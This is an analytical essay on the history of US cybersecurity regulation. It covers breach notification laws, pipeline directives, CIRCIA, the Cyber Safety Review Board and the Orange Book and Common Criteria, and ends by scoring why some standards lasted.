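An insurer needs to know how often breaches happen to price their risk, but before 2003 no general American law required companies to disclose them. A duty to report is much less demanding than the card industry's hundreds of controls. A company must tell a particular recipient about certain events by a deadline, and it can comply even if its security is terrible. American lawmakers have taken this approach to stolen personal data, where the affected people receive a letter, and to attacks on critical infrastructure, where the government receives a report.

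### California's law and the ChoicePoint letters

In April 2002 an intruder got into a California payroll database with details of about 265,000 state employees, who learned of it only weeks later. State legislators were on the payroll too. That year they passed the first general breach notification law in the country, in force from July 2003. Joe Simitian, one of the legislators behind it, later attributed its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents, as Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) recount in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*

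California's breach notification law attracted wide attention in February 2005. ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, had discovered that some of its customers were criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It wrote to about 35,000 Californians because only California required notice. Officials in other states demanded letters for their residents too, and ChoicePoint eventually notified 163,000 people.

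Eight more states had notification laws in force by the end of that year, and another 19 followed in 2006. By 2018 every state had one. Romanosky and colleagues cite an older theory that state legislators hesitate to be the first to adopt a law but find it hard to resist once the law seems normal. The laws also apply based on where the customer lives, regardless of where the company is. A shop in Oregon with Californian customers already had to comply with California's law, so Oregon's own version added few new requirements.

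### Trigger, deadline and recipient

The trigger is the event that makes a notice compulsory. By 2009 at least 25 states required notice whenever an unauthorised person had probably acquired the data, while others required it only if harm was likely. Suppose a thief steals a company laptop with 10,000 customers' tax details, and the police recover it a day later with no sign that anyone opened the files. The company might have to send 10,000 letters under the first rule and none under the second.

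Many breach notification laws set no fixed deadline and require notice "without unreasonable delay". Those that set one usually allow 45, 60 or 90 days, according to *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024). All of the laws require notice to the people whose data the company lost, and some states also require notice to the attorney general or the credit reporting agencies.

Penalties for failing to report a breach vary widely by state. In 2009, the maximum was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida. A company that doesn't report a breach might escape any penalty unless a bank traces fraud back to it or an employee discloses the breach.

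### The measured effect on identity theft

Legislators hoped that people notified of a breach would protect themselves, and that companies would improve their security to avoid sending such notices. Comparing the number of known breaches before and after a law can't show whether this happened, because companies must then report breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

Romanosky and colleagues used complaints of identity theft to the FTC instead. They divided 2002 to 2009 into 16 half-years, which gave 800 observations across the 50 states. In simplified form, their model is

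log *T* = *βL* + *s* + *p* + controls

where *T* is the number of complaints in a state during a half-year and *L* is 1 if the state has a law and 0 if not. The term *s* absorbs whatever is permanently different about the state, and *p* absorbs whatever affected every state in that period. The controls include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. What remains, *β*, shows whether complaints changed after a state's law took effect by more than they changed elsewhere.

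The reduction is 5.7 per cent in the manuscript, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8, and 6.1 per cent in the article Romanosky and colleagues published. The result is fairly fragile. When the manuscript measures complaints per 100,000 people, the reduction is about 4 per cent and only marginally significant. Stricter laws did no better than lenient ones. An earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no significant effect, according to Romanosky's account in Dissent's *Recommended: Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws* (2010).

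The abstract describes a reduction in identity theft *caused by data breaches*, but the model uses all reported identity theft, since victims often don't know the cause. According to the manuscript, breaches account for at most 30 per cent of cases with a known cause. If that share held for all cases, a 5.7 per cent fall in the total would require breach-related theft to fall by at least 19 per cent, which seems a large effect for a notification letter.

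Many people who receive a breach notice do nothing. Fewer than 10 per cent of those ChoicePoint notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring, and an FTC survey found that 44 per cent of identity theft victims had ignored breach notices. Critics predicted early on that people would stop reading the notices if they received too many. Romanosky and colleagues found some evidence of a reduction in identity theft about a year after a notification law took effect, but none at eighteen months. This would fit the critics' prediction, though they offer it only as a possible explanation.

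Kesari used data up to 2020 to study which parts of the laws mattered. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a "synthetic" twin from states without it, weighted so that their combined complaint rate followed the same path as the state's before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates after adoption.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
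| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Notice if thieves take encrypted data along with the key | −11.5% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

Notifying a regulator or a credit agency as well seems to help more than only sending consumers a letter. Kesari can't isolate the reason, but both have more expertise than the average consumer, and a regulator can investigate. The result in the last row is surprising. Kesari suggests that a company that must investigate before claiming an exception may learn about its own security, and that the chance to avoid sending a notice gives it a reason to limit the harm beforehand.

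These figures should be read with caution, especially the estimate for deadlines, where the synthetic twins matched worst. Kesari also acknowledges that Sullivan and Maniff, using an ordinary regression on data up to 2015, found that deadlines and encryption rules *increased* identity theft. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no fall in the misuse of data over the longer term. The visibility problem affects counts of breaches, but the finding about misuse is harder to dismiss.

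Customers also don't seem to punish companies much for breaches. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) found no decline in revenue at an American retailer after it disclosed a large breach. Notification laws have survived, and companies now routinely plan for them. Their effect on identity theft is probably small, but no one has firmly established it.

### Colonial Pipeline and the pipeline directives

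On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast, found ransomware on its business computers. It shut the pipeline as a precaution and took five days to restart it, while drivers queued at petrol stations. The company paid the attackers about $4.4 million. Its chief executive later told senators that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password, like the retired engineer's account in the water utility example.

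The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), better known for airport screening, also oversees pipeline security. It had relied on voluntary guidelines, but it could already issue emergency directives without public consultation, and it did so on 27 May, less than three weeks after the shutdown. Operators of the most important pipelines had to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours, appoint a coordinator who was always reachable, and compare their practices with the guidelines within 30 days.

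In July 2021 the TSA added a much more prescriptive directive, with specific technical measures and a deadline for each. The agency considered the text sensitive and did not publish it. Operators objected that they had had little say and that many of the measures came from office computing. An office can restart its computers overnight to install a patch, but a pipeline operator may have to test the patch with the equipment's manufacturer and wait for a planned shutdown, because a faulty patch could stop the flow of fuel or disable a safety control. Operators could ask to use alternative measures, but the TSA's staff had to review each request.

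The TSA had already extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours when it rewrote the directive in July 2022 to specify outcomes. Each operator had to separate its networks so that the pipeline could keep running if the office systems failed, control who had access, monitor for intruders and patch according to risk. It wrote its own plan for achieving this, which TSA inspectors could enforce once the agency had approved it. Operators also had to test regularly whether their measures worked.

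This is a better design than the attestation that followed SolarWinds, because an inspector has something specific to check. But it depends heavily on the TSA having enough staff who understand pipelines, and outsiders can't judge how demanding the operators' plans are because the plans are confidential. The July 2021 version of the directive lasted a year. The TSA renewed the rewritten version in 2023 and 2024, and proposed a permanent rule in November 2024. The rewrite kept the duty to report and changed only the deadline, which it extended, perhaps because calling CISA does not put the pipeline at risk.

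### A reporting law without a final rule

In March 2022 President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which covers far more than pipelines. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns raised by SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, a covered organisation will have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

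CISA published a draft of the rule in April 2024. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agency then missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and a target of May 2026. SC Media attributes some of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still under review on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

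The TSA took less than three weeks to require reports from pipeline operators, while CIRCIA has taken more than four and a half years. The main difference is reach. Frank Balonis, a security executive whom Poireault interviewed, estimated that CIRCIA would cover about 316,000 organisations across 16 sectors. About 72,000 of them are defence contractors that already report incidents to the Pentagon. Many organisations that commented on the draft asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident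 reporting* (2026).

That work may produce a better rule, but the delay has drawbacks. Public alarm about Colonial Pipeline faded long ago, and the agency that will receive the reports has shrunk. Starks's *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (2026) put the departures at around 1,000, though Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026) reported that the agency was preparing to fill hundreds of positions.

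### What makes a report useful

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They distinguish between collecting reports so that others can learn to avoid the same failure and collecting them to hold somebody accountable. A single system rarely does both well, because people report less when they expect to be fined for it.

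CIRCIA tries to reconcile the two by protecting organisations that report and penalising those that don't. Under the proposed rule, nobody could obtain a report through a freedom of information request or use it as evidence in an enforcement action against the organisation that filed it. If an organisation failed to report, CISA could subpoena the information and refer the case to the Justice Department. But Balonis notes that the protection would not cover the incident itself or anything the organisation handed over under subpoena. A company's lawyers may therefore still advise it to say as little as the form allows. Companies that share information voluntarily have separate protection under a 2015 law, which is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to CyberEyeQ Newsletter.

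Aviation went further by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send these reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. This works partly because pilots keep flying and benefit from each other's reports. A company that has just suffered a breach may think that reporting it would mainly help its competitors.

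The reporting threshold determines how many reports arrive. If each of CIRCIA's 316,000 organisations reported one minor event a year, CISA would receive about 865 reports a day, and its analysts might miss the important ones. A threshold based on serious harm keeps the number manageable but excludes near misses. Neither the domain name flaw of 2008 nor the twelve unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's address would have qualified. A sensible system might require reports of serious harm and invite reports of near misses through a separate, protected channel. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

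Collecting reports from several sources can also make it easier to correct errors in any one of them. Wei and Heim cite research estimating that the aviation agency's systems captured 91 per cent of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added detail to another 7 per cent. CIRCIA depends mostly on the victim, who may understand the attack poorly after 72 hours and have reasons to play it down.

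Someone then has to compare the reports and explain them to others. In its new reporting form, released in November 2026, CISA asks companies to describe an attacker's behaviour using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. If five hospitals describe the same technique in the same words, an analyst can see that one group may be attacking all of them and warn a sixth. The warning helps only if it arrives quickly and contains enough information to act on, so confidentiality for the victim can't extend to the technical details.

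### The Cyber Safety Review Board

A victim's report covers only what the victim knew and chose to disclose. Finding out why an attack succeeded requires an independent investigation. The 2021 executive order that led to the attestation rule also created the Cyber Safety Review Board for this purpose, with members from government and industry. The board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes.

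The order told the board to start with SolarWinds, but it began in 2022 with Log4j and never published a review of SolarWinds. Its second report covered Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers who had broken into several large companies. Its third, in April 2024, showed what an investigation could add to a company's own account. In 2023, Chinese intruders had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge credentials and read senior American officials' email. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture. It also found that Microsoft still didn't know how the intruders had obtained the key, although the company had published a likely explanation and left it uncorrected for months.

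A reporting form would not have produced that finding, because Microsoft would have filled it in with its own mistaken explanation. A month after the board's report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Microsoft had announced a security programme before the report came out, so the report doesn't account for all of this change, but few other documents in these histories have so visibly affected such a large company.

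The board had no power to demand evidence, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. Its members held other jobs, some of them at technology companies with an interest in what it found. It chose its cases with the government, which may help explain why it never examined the government's own failures over SolarWinds.

In January 2025, within days of President Trump's return to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one. Toby Murray, a cybersecurity professor, called the move risky in *Trump has fired a major cyber security investigations body*. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone and broadband networks, and it never published its findings. *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026) presents later attacks as results of the dismissal. Their timing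 alone can't show that the dismissal caused them, since the board investigated attacks after they happened and took months to report.

The NTSB is much harder to remove than the Cyber Safety Review Board was. Congress established the NTSB by law as an independent agency, gave it the power to compel evidence, and barred the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The Cyber Safety Review Board had none of these advantages, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members with just a memorandum.

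## Government evaluation of secure computers since 1983

Unlike the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated attacks that had already succeeded, the US Defense Department tried to prevent attacks when it published graded criteria for secure computers in 1983. Government experts tested commercial products against the criteria so agencies would know which to buy. No single break-in prompted the criteria. Experts had foreseen the problem and worked on it for sixteen years without the time pressure that follows a breach. If haste were the main reason security standards go wrong, these criteria should have done well.

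### A warning in 1970

Early military computers stood in locked rooms and ran one job at a time. In the 1960s computers began to serve many people at once, often through distant terminals, and one user's program might be able to read another's secrets. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) traces the Defense Department's concern to 1967, when the department was buying more of these shared machines and its contractors wanted to know how to secure them. The department appointed a task force, whose conclusions became known as the Ware Report after the task force's chairman.

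The task force thought existing technology could provide acceptable security if every user had a clearance and every terminal was under guard, but not if some users had no clearance. Nobody could verify that a large program was free of errors, and engineers would keep changing it. The report called certification of a system "not a fully developed technique" but still recommended it, with tests by people who had not designed the system, some unannounced attempts to break in, and new tests after major changes.

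The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly carried unclassified cargo, but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted one computer for both, which the report had ruled out. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes a decade of government-funded attempts to build such a machine. Lipner worked on the problem himself in the 1970s and later ran a security programme at Microsoft. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the strategy so that the government would write criteria and commercial manufacturers would build products to meet them.

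In 1981, a new centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) took charge of evaluating secure computers. Its criteria, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), became known as the Orange Book because of their orange cover.

### From D to A1

The Orange Book has seven classes, and each adds to the requirements of the one below. The table's last column is the total of Lipner's yearly counts, which include new versions of products that had already passed.

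| Class | Main addition | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; minimal protection | – |
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, records of who did what, and no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A search for hidden ways to leak data, and severe penetration testing | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse thoroughly | 5 |
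| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

The biggest step is from C2 to B1. Suppose an officer opens a secret list of flights and sorts it with a program borrowed from a colleague. Hidden code in the program tries to copy the list into a file that anyone can read. A C2 system allows this because the program runs with the officer's permissions, which include copying the list. A B1 system labels the list secret and stops any program working at that level from writing to a file with a lower label. The same rule stops the officer from writing an unclassified note in that session.

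Some of the people involved had reason to expect that inconvenience. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, who later helped to develop the Orange Book, recalls an experimental system used at the Pentagon during the Vietnam War. It gave each new file the highest classification of anything its author had opened in that session, and restricted access to people who were allowed to see everything the author had opened. Users regularly created files that they could not open again.

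The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels". They expected manufacturers to pass at C2 with their existing products, add labels to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military really wanted.

### Arguments over what the criteria meant

A May 1982 draft of the criteria named real or planned systems as examples of each class, but the final version left them out. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and understood one another's vocabulary. The evaluations were done by different people, who had only the text to guide them.

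IBM was among the first to be disappointed by a rating. The draft criteria had named RACF, IBM's add-on for controlling access to mainframe files, as an example of C2, but in 1984 it received the lower C1 rating. Lipner found no document giving the reason, but discussion at the time centred on RACF's failure to ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought the necessary check would slow the computer too much. A competing product, ACF2, had the check and received C2 at about the same time.

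Lipner admits that IBM should have foreseen this problem from the text of the Orange Book. The case shows that examples can mislead as well as help, since RACF had evidently not been checked against the draft's requirements.

The text did not settle other disputes. C2 required controls on access to "named objects", such as files, but it was unclear whether a channel through which two running programs exchange messages counted as one. It was also unclear whether the login rules applied to operators who worked in the machine room and could simply pick up the printouts. Evaluators and manufacturers argued over such questions in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", a definition so open-ended that it was hard to design a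 product to meet it.

For C2 and B1 the Orange Book asked for only brief design documents. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted much more. Their motive was reasonable, because they wanted to treat every product consistently and could not approve a system they didn't understand. But the result was paperwork compliance. Manufacturers hired staff or contractors to write documents that, Lipner says, served to satisfy the evaluators and did not guide the engineers building the product.

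Ross Anderson writes in *Assurance and Sustainability* that a government evaluation could take two or three years, by which time the product was obsolete. The Defense Department had hoped common standards would enlarge the market for secure computers and bring prices down, but few customers wanted old technology, so the market stayed small.

### "C2 by '92"

By the end of 1990 the centre had completed 20 evaluations. Only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above, and both had received government research money. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system that year because it saw too small a market. IBM had built a B2 version of Xenix, an operating system for personal computers, and then gave it to a consulting company founded by Walker.

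Commercial customers did not want secrecy labels. A bank may worry more about a clerk changing a balance than seeing one, and labels designed to contain secrets do little to prevent the change. In *Computer Security Policy Issues*, Ware (1987) acknowledged that government and business faced different threats but concluded that uniform safeguards would be essential. The standard model behind the labels proved almost unusable even for military users in a Navy experiment with secure email. Designers could make it workable by exempting certain trusted programs, but each exemption weakened the model's guarantee.

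The centre lowered its target. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, with the slogan "C2 by '92". Manufacturers generally submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation, so agencies soon found it hard to buy a commercial one that had not passed.

There were 56 evaluations from 1991 to 1998, including 17 in 1994, compared with 20 in the previous seven years. This suggests that a purchasing rule can get many products approved when the requirement is close to what manufacturers already sell.

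But Lipner's figures imply that 24 of those 56 evaluations were at B1 and only 20 at C2. The policy did not require B1, so it can't account for the whole increase. Repeat evaluations of the same products inflate the B1 figure, and the policy's effect is hard to isolate because there was no comparable group of buyers outside it. The count also doesn't measure whether agencies used the features they had bought. Lipner believes customers never used some of them. An administrator could install a C2 system, give everyone access to every file and still satisfy the purchasing rule.

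### The Common Criteria

The American programme accepted only American manufacturers. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom produced joint criteria, which the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) compared with the Orange Book. A company selling in both the United States and Europe had to go through two evaluations. In the late 1990s the governments replaced both systems with the Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation.

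Under the Common Criteria, each type of product can have its own *protection profile*, a document that lists its security requirements, so not every product needs military secrecy labels. Seven assurance levels describe how thoroughly evaluators examine a product, from simple functional tests at level 1 to a formally verified design at level 7.

The new scheme also adopted the European way of paying for evaluations. Previously, NSA staff had tested products at public expense for the government, which would use them. Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer generally chooses and pays a licensed laboratory, much as a card business hires its own assessor. This relieved the bottleneck at the NSA but gave laboratories a reason to be lenient. Anderson reports that manufacturers shopped around for the easiest one, and that under the earlier European criteria no laboratory ever lost its licence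 for cutting corners.

Manufacturers could also influence the profiles. A 1999 profile for cash machines stated that its authors had "elected not to include any security policy", and it missed several problems that were already well known. A company could get its product certified by limiting the evaluation to the parts it found easy to secure.

### Why certified products did no better

In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software. According to Lipner, their work showed that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He cites a 2008 talk at the Common Criteria's own conference, which is a notable admission but not a controlled comparison. Popular products were more likely both to be certified and to attract attackers, so a modest benefit from evaluation could have gone unnoticed.

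Defenders of the scheme say it removes real flaws. Jonathan Rolf, who recently retired as head of the American scheme, told Daly (2026) that many test cases show evaluators finding problems and getting them out of products. A calculation by Anderson shows that this can be true even if certified products are no harder to attack.

Suppose an operating system has a million flaws, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours a year finds about ten. A defender who tests for 100 million hours finds about 100,000, a tenth of the total, and so has fixed on average only one of the attacker's ten. The attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and the chance that the defender has found all ten is about one in ten billion.

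Many real flaws share a cause, so a change in how programmers write software can remove a whole group of them at once. Evaluating finished software is unlikely to bring about such a change, particularly if a contractor writes the design documents after the product is built.

Certificates also go out of date quickly, because each covers one version of a product and manufacturers now issue security patches every month. A buyer may have to choose between the certified version and one that fixes the latest known hole. The Ware Report had recommended new tests after major changes, but these are hard to afford. Rolf put the cost of keeping products certified at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, perhaps more than a million, and noted that new mobile phones appear about every six months. Cloud services change continuously, so there is no obvious version to test.

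### Reform and present state

The member governments eventually concluded that detailed examination based on extensive design documents brought no benefit, and moved towards narrow profiles that specify particular security features and the tests for each. In March 2014 the American scheme announced that it would test only specified functions, because broad evaluation of operating systems, the Orange Book's original purpose, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

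This made the results easier to compare and dispute, which should have reduced arguments over interpretation. It also reduced what a buyer can learn from a certificate, because a computer can pass a test for locking an account after five wrong passwords and still have another weakness that lets an attacker in.

The scheme is still in use, though without most of its original ambitions. The Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* lists 36 countries, half of which issue certificates while the other half only accept them. The United Kingdom switched from issuing certificates to only accepting them in 2019, after its government decided that the criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security. The testing company atsec's *One year of EUCC* describes how a single EU scheme is replacing the national ones. In May, ISO (2026) published a new edition of the part of the standard that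 covers security functions.

The number of current certificates has also grown, from 1,472 in 2020 to 1,794 in July 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List*. Of these, 708 are for chips and smart cards, and 257 are for multi-function devices, mostly office machines that print, copy and scan. Only 39 are for operating systems. Smart cards suit this kind of evaluation better than most products because a manufacturer may sell millions of copies of one small design and rarely change it. Payment rules and electronic signature laws also require certification for some of these devices.

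Governments don't fully trust one another's certificates. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, when one member certifies a product at level 3 or higher, the others only have to treat it as level 2, unless the product follows a jointly written profile. Canada's government runs one of the certification schemes, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* advises buyers not to judge a product's risk by its certificate alone.

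### What the Orange Book left behind

The best argument for the Orange Book is its C2 class. The individual logins, file permissions and audit records that C2 required are now ordinary features of commercial operating systems, and most large manufacturers of the time sought C2 evaluations. If the criteria made these features common, they improved security for far more people than ever used a B2 system.

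Lipner considers it an open question whether manufacturers would have added these features anyway. There is some reason to think they would have. RACF, ACF2 and a third similar product were already on sale when the first draft came out, so some customers were paying for access controls without a government rating. Businesses with many employees on one computer needed such controls for their own reasons. The Orange Book may have made the features arrive sooner and work more consistently, but nobody has measured by how much.

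The higher classes also have defenders. In GCN (2017), one of A1's developers argued that it would substantially reduce the danger of attackers planting hidden code in a system. Experience can't refute this, because the expectation that customers would pay for A1 systems proved wrong, and they bought so few that attackers had little occasion to test them. The finding about evaluated products applies mainly to the lower classes and to the Common Criteria.

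Lipner thinks the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. One drawback, in his view, was that researchers spent years on secrecy labels and formal models that few customers wanted. The lawyer Stewart Baker, once the NSA's general counsel, is only slightly more positive. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a paper Microsoft published in 2025, he calls the practice of setting security standards and testing systems against them "at best a partial success". He expects its failures to hold lessons for AI safety standards, but also considers it the closest thing anyone has found to an answer.

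## What separated the standards that lasted from those that faded

Most large manufacturers sought a rating in the Orange Book's C2 class, but the centre completed only four evaluations in the A1 class. Both classes had the same owner, the same evaluators and the same sixteen years of preparation, so ownership can't explain the difference. Scoring the requirements from all six histories on one scale gives a rough idea of what can.

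### Scores for thirteen requirements

Each requirement gets 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the three proposed causes, judged on the day it took effect.

- **Tools:** 2 if the people who had to act could get a working, affordable tool; 1 if the tools were incomplete, risky or needed a specialist; 0 if there were hardly any.
- **Owner:** 2 if one body maintained the standard; 1 if several shared the job; 0 if nobody did it.
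- **Enforcement:** 2 if ignoring the requirement had a nearly certain cost; 1 if a penalty existed but might never come; 0 if there was none.

The three outcomes use the same scale.

- **Adoption:** 2 if at least three-quarters of the covered parties complied in the latest usable count; 1 if between a fifth and three-quarters did; 0 if fewer did.
- **Effect:** 2 if complying clearly changed a party's systems or decisions; 1 if the change was partial or the evidence is mixed; 0 if there is no sign of change. This looks only at parties that complied, so a requirement that few followed can still score 2.
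- **Survival:** 2 if the covered parties still followed the requirement after five years; 1 if only a weaker or provisional version remained; 0 if it had gone.

A requirement counts as lasting if its outcome scores total at least 5. A question mark means that an informed reader could reasonably score the item one point higher or lower. DNSSEC has two rows because only federal agencies were ordered to adopt it. The Orange Book has one row for C2 and another for classes B2 to A1.

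| Requirement | Tools | Owner | Enforcement | Adoption | Effect | Survival | Outcome total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate logs | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Chip cards | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Port randomisation | 2 | 1? | 0 | 2? | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Orange Book, C2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1? | 2? | 5 |
| DNSSEC, US agencies | 1 | 2 | 0? | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| PCI DSS | 2? | 2 | 1 | 1? | 1? | 2 | 4 |
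| Breach notices | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1? | 1? | 2 | 4 |
| DNSSEC, other domains | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pipeline directives | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1? | 1? | 1? | 3 |
| SBOMs (US) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1? | 1? | 1? | 3 |
| Pinning | 1? | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Orange Book, B2 to A1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2? | 0 | 2 |
| Attestations | 1? | 1 | 1? | 1? | 0? | 0 | 1 |

Some of the question marks reflect missing data. The adoption score for port randomisation is based on vendors shipping it as an ordinary update, not on a count of resolvers. Pipeline operators' security plans are confidential, so their scores are little better than guesses. PCI DSS has plenty of data, but its adoption score depends on the measure used. For 2023, it would be 0 if a business had to meet every requirement to count, and 2 if the measure were the average share of controls in place.

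### Tools, owners and penalties

The hypothesis about tools fits best. The six requirements that score 2 for tools average 5.2 out of 6 for outcomes, and the other seven average 2.7. PCI DSS is the hardest case for it to explain, because firewalls, encryption and scanners were on sale and most businesses still let something lapse between assessments. But a tool that is available from the start may not help much by the third year if it needs constant attention, as most PCI DSS controls do.

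The gap between those averages also depends on how disputed outcomes are judged. If each were scored one point less favourably to the hypothesis, the averages would be 4.0 and 3.9, a negligible difference.

Ownership explains very little about which standards lasted. Requirements with one clear owner average 4.0 for outcomes, and those with several average 3.5. Port randomisation lasted even though each vendor maintained only its own product. Pinning had an owner, but the browser makers used their control to remove it. No requirement in the table scores 0 for ownership, so the hypothesis that ownership matters could still be right about standards that nobody maintains.

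The two requirements with a nearly certain penalty, certificate logs and chip cards, have perfect outcome scores. The five with an uncertain penalty average 3.4, and the six with no penalty average 3.5. An uncertain penalty seems to work about as well as none, which would explain why PCI DSS's fines did so little to secure TJX's wireless networks.

Port randomisation is the clearest evidence that a requirement can last without enforcement. Operators who installed the patch were protecting their own customers, which fits Thaler and Aboba's argument about incentives. So guaranteed enforcement may be enough to make a requirement last when tools are ready, but it isn't necessary.

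### Other possible explanations

Pinning, DNSSEC in federal agencies and DNSSEC elsewhere have the same scores for tools, owner and enforcement, but their outcomes total 2, 5 and 3, so some other factor must have affected the outcomes.

One possible reason some standards lasted is that a machine can check compliance with them. Software can tell in seconds whether a domain has a valid signature or a terminal read a chip, but not whether a company has kept quiet about a breach. The six requirements that a machine can check (logs, chips, ports, pinning and both kinds of DNSSEC) average 4.7 for outcomes, and the rest average 3.1. Federal agencies improved after the government began scanning their domains every week. Anyone could have scanned the .com domains too, but nobody with authority over their owners was waiting for the results. Automatic checks make reliable enforcement possible, but someone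 still has to impose consequences for failing them.

Several standards lasted partly because only a few parties had to act. A few certificate authorities logged certificates for millions of websites, and a few vendors wrote the patch that randomized DNS source ports. DNSSEC signing was far more common at companies that switched it on by default. Chip cards are the exception, since millions of American shops had to buy terminals. Most did, because each had its own incentive to.

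Shops had a reason to adopt chip terminals because the card networks had moved costs onto shops without them. Attestations and DNSSEC put costs in the wrong place: attestations on the agency enforcing the rule, and DNSSEC on the domain owner trying to comply. Who bears the cost probably matters more than the number of parties, since it also explains why chip terminals were an exception.

*Staged introduction* is harder to credit by itself with making a standard last. Chrome's stages helped because each one exposed errors that could be fixed before the next. OMB also planned stages for attestations, but nobody checked the forms, so the government could learn very little from the first stage to use in the second.

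Whether a standard survives a change of government depends partly on its legal form. A new administration ended the attestation rule with a memorandum, while breach notices rest on the statutes of fifty states. Standards owned by private companies, such as Google and the card networks, don't depend on elections. Yet the DNSSEC order of August 2008 was also only a memorandum, issued five months before a change of president, and agencies were still following it years later. A memorandum is easy to repeal, but someone has to want to repeal it, and suppliers and officials had more reason to resent an attestation form that seemed to achieve nothing than the DNSSEC order.

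### How encrypted web traffic became the default

Encrypted browsing is a useful check because the scoring did not include it. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, requires a site to have a certificate. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that 55 to 70 per cent of page loads were still unencrypted in 2015, and attributes this to the expense and inconvenience of certificates. The five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate, and installing one often took an administrator more than an hour. Owners failed to renew about 20 per cent of certificates on time.

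In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates. Software on the web server automatically proves that it controls the domain, then obtains, installs and renews the certificate. Each certificate lasts only 90 days, partly so that the tedium of renewing by hand pushes people to automate it.

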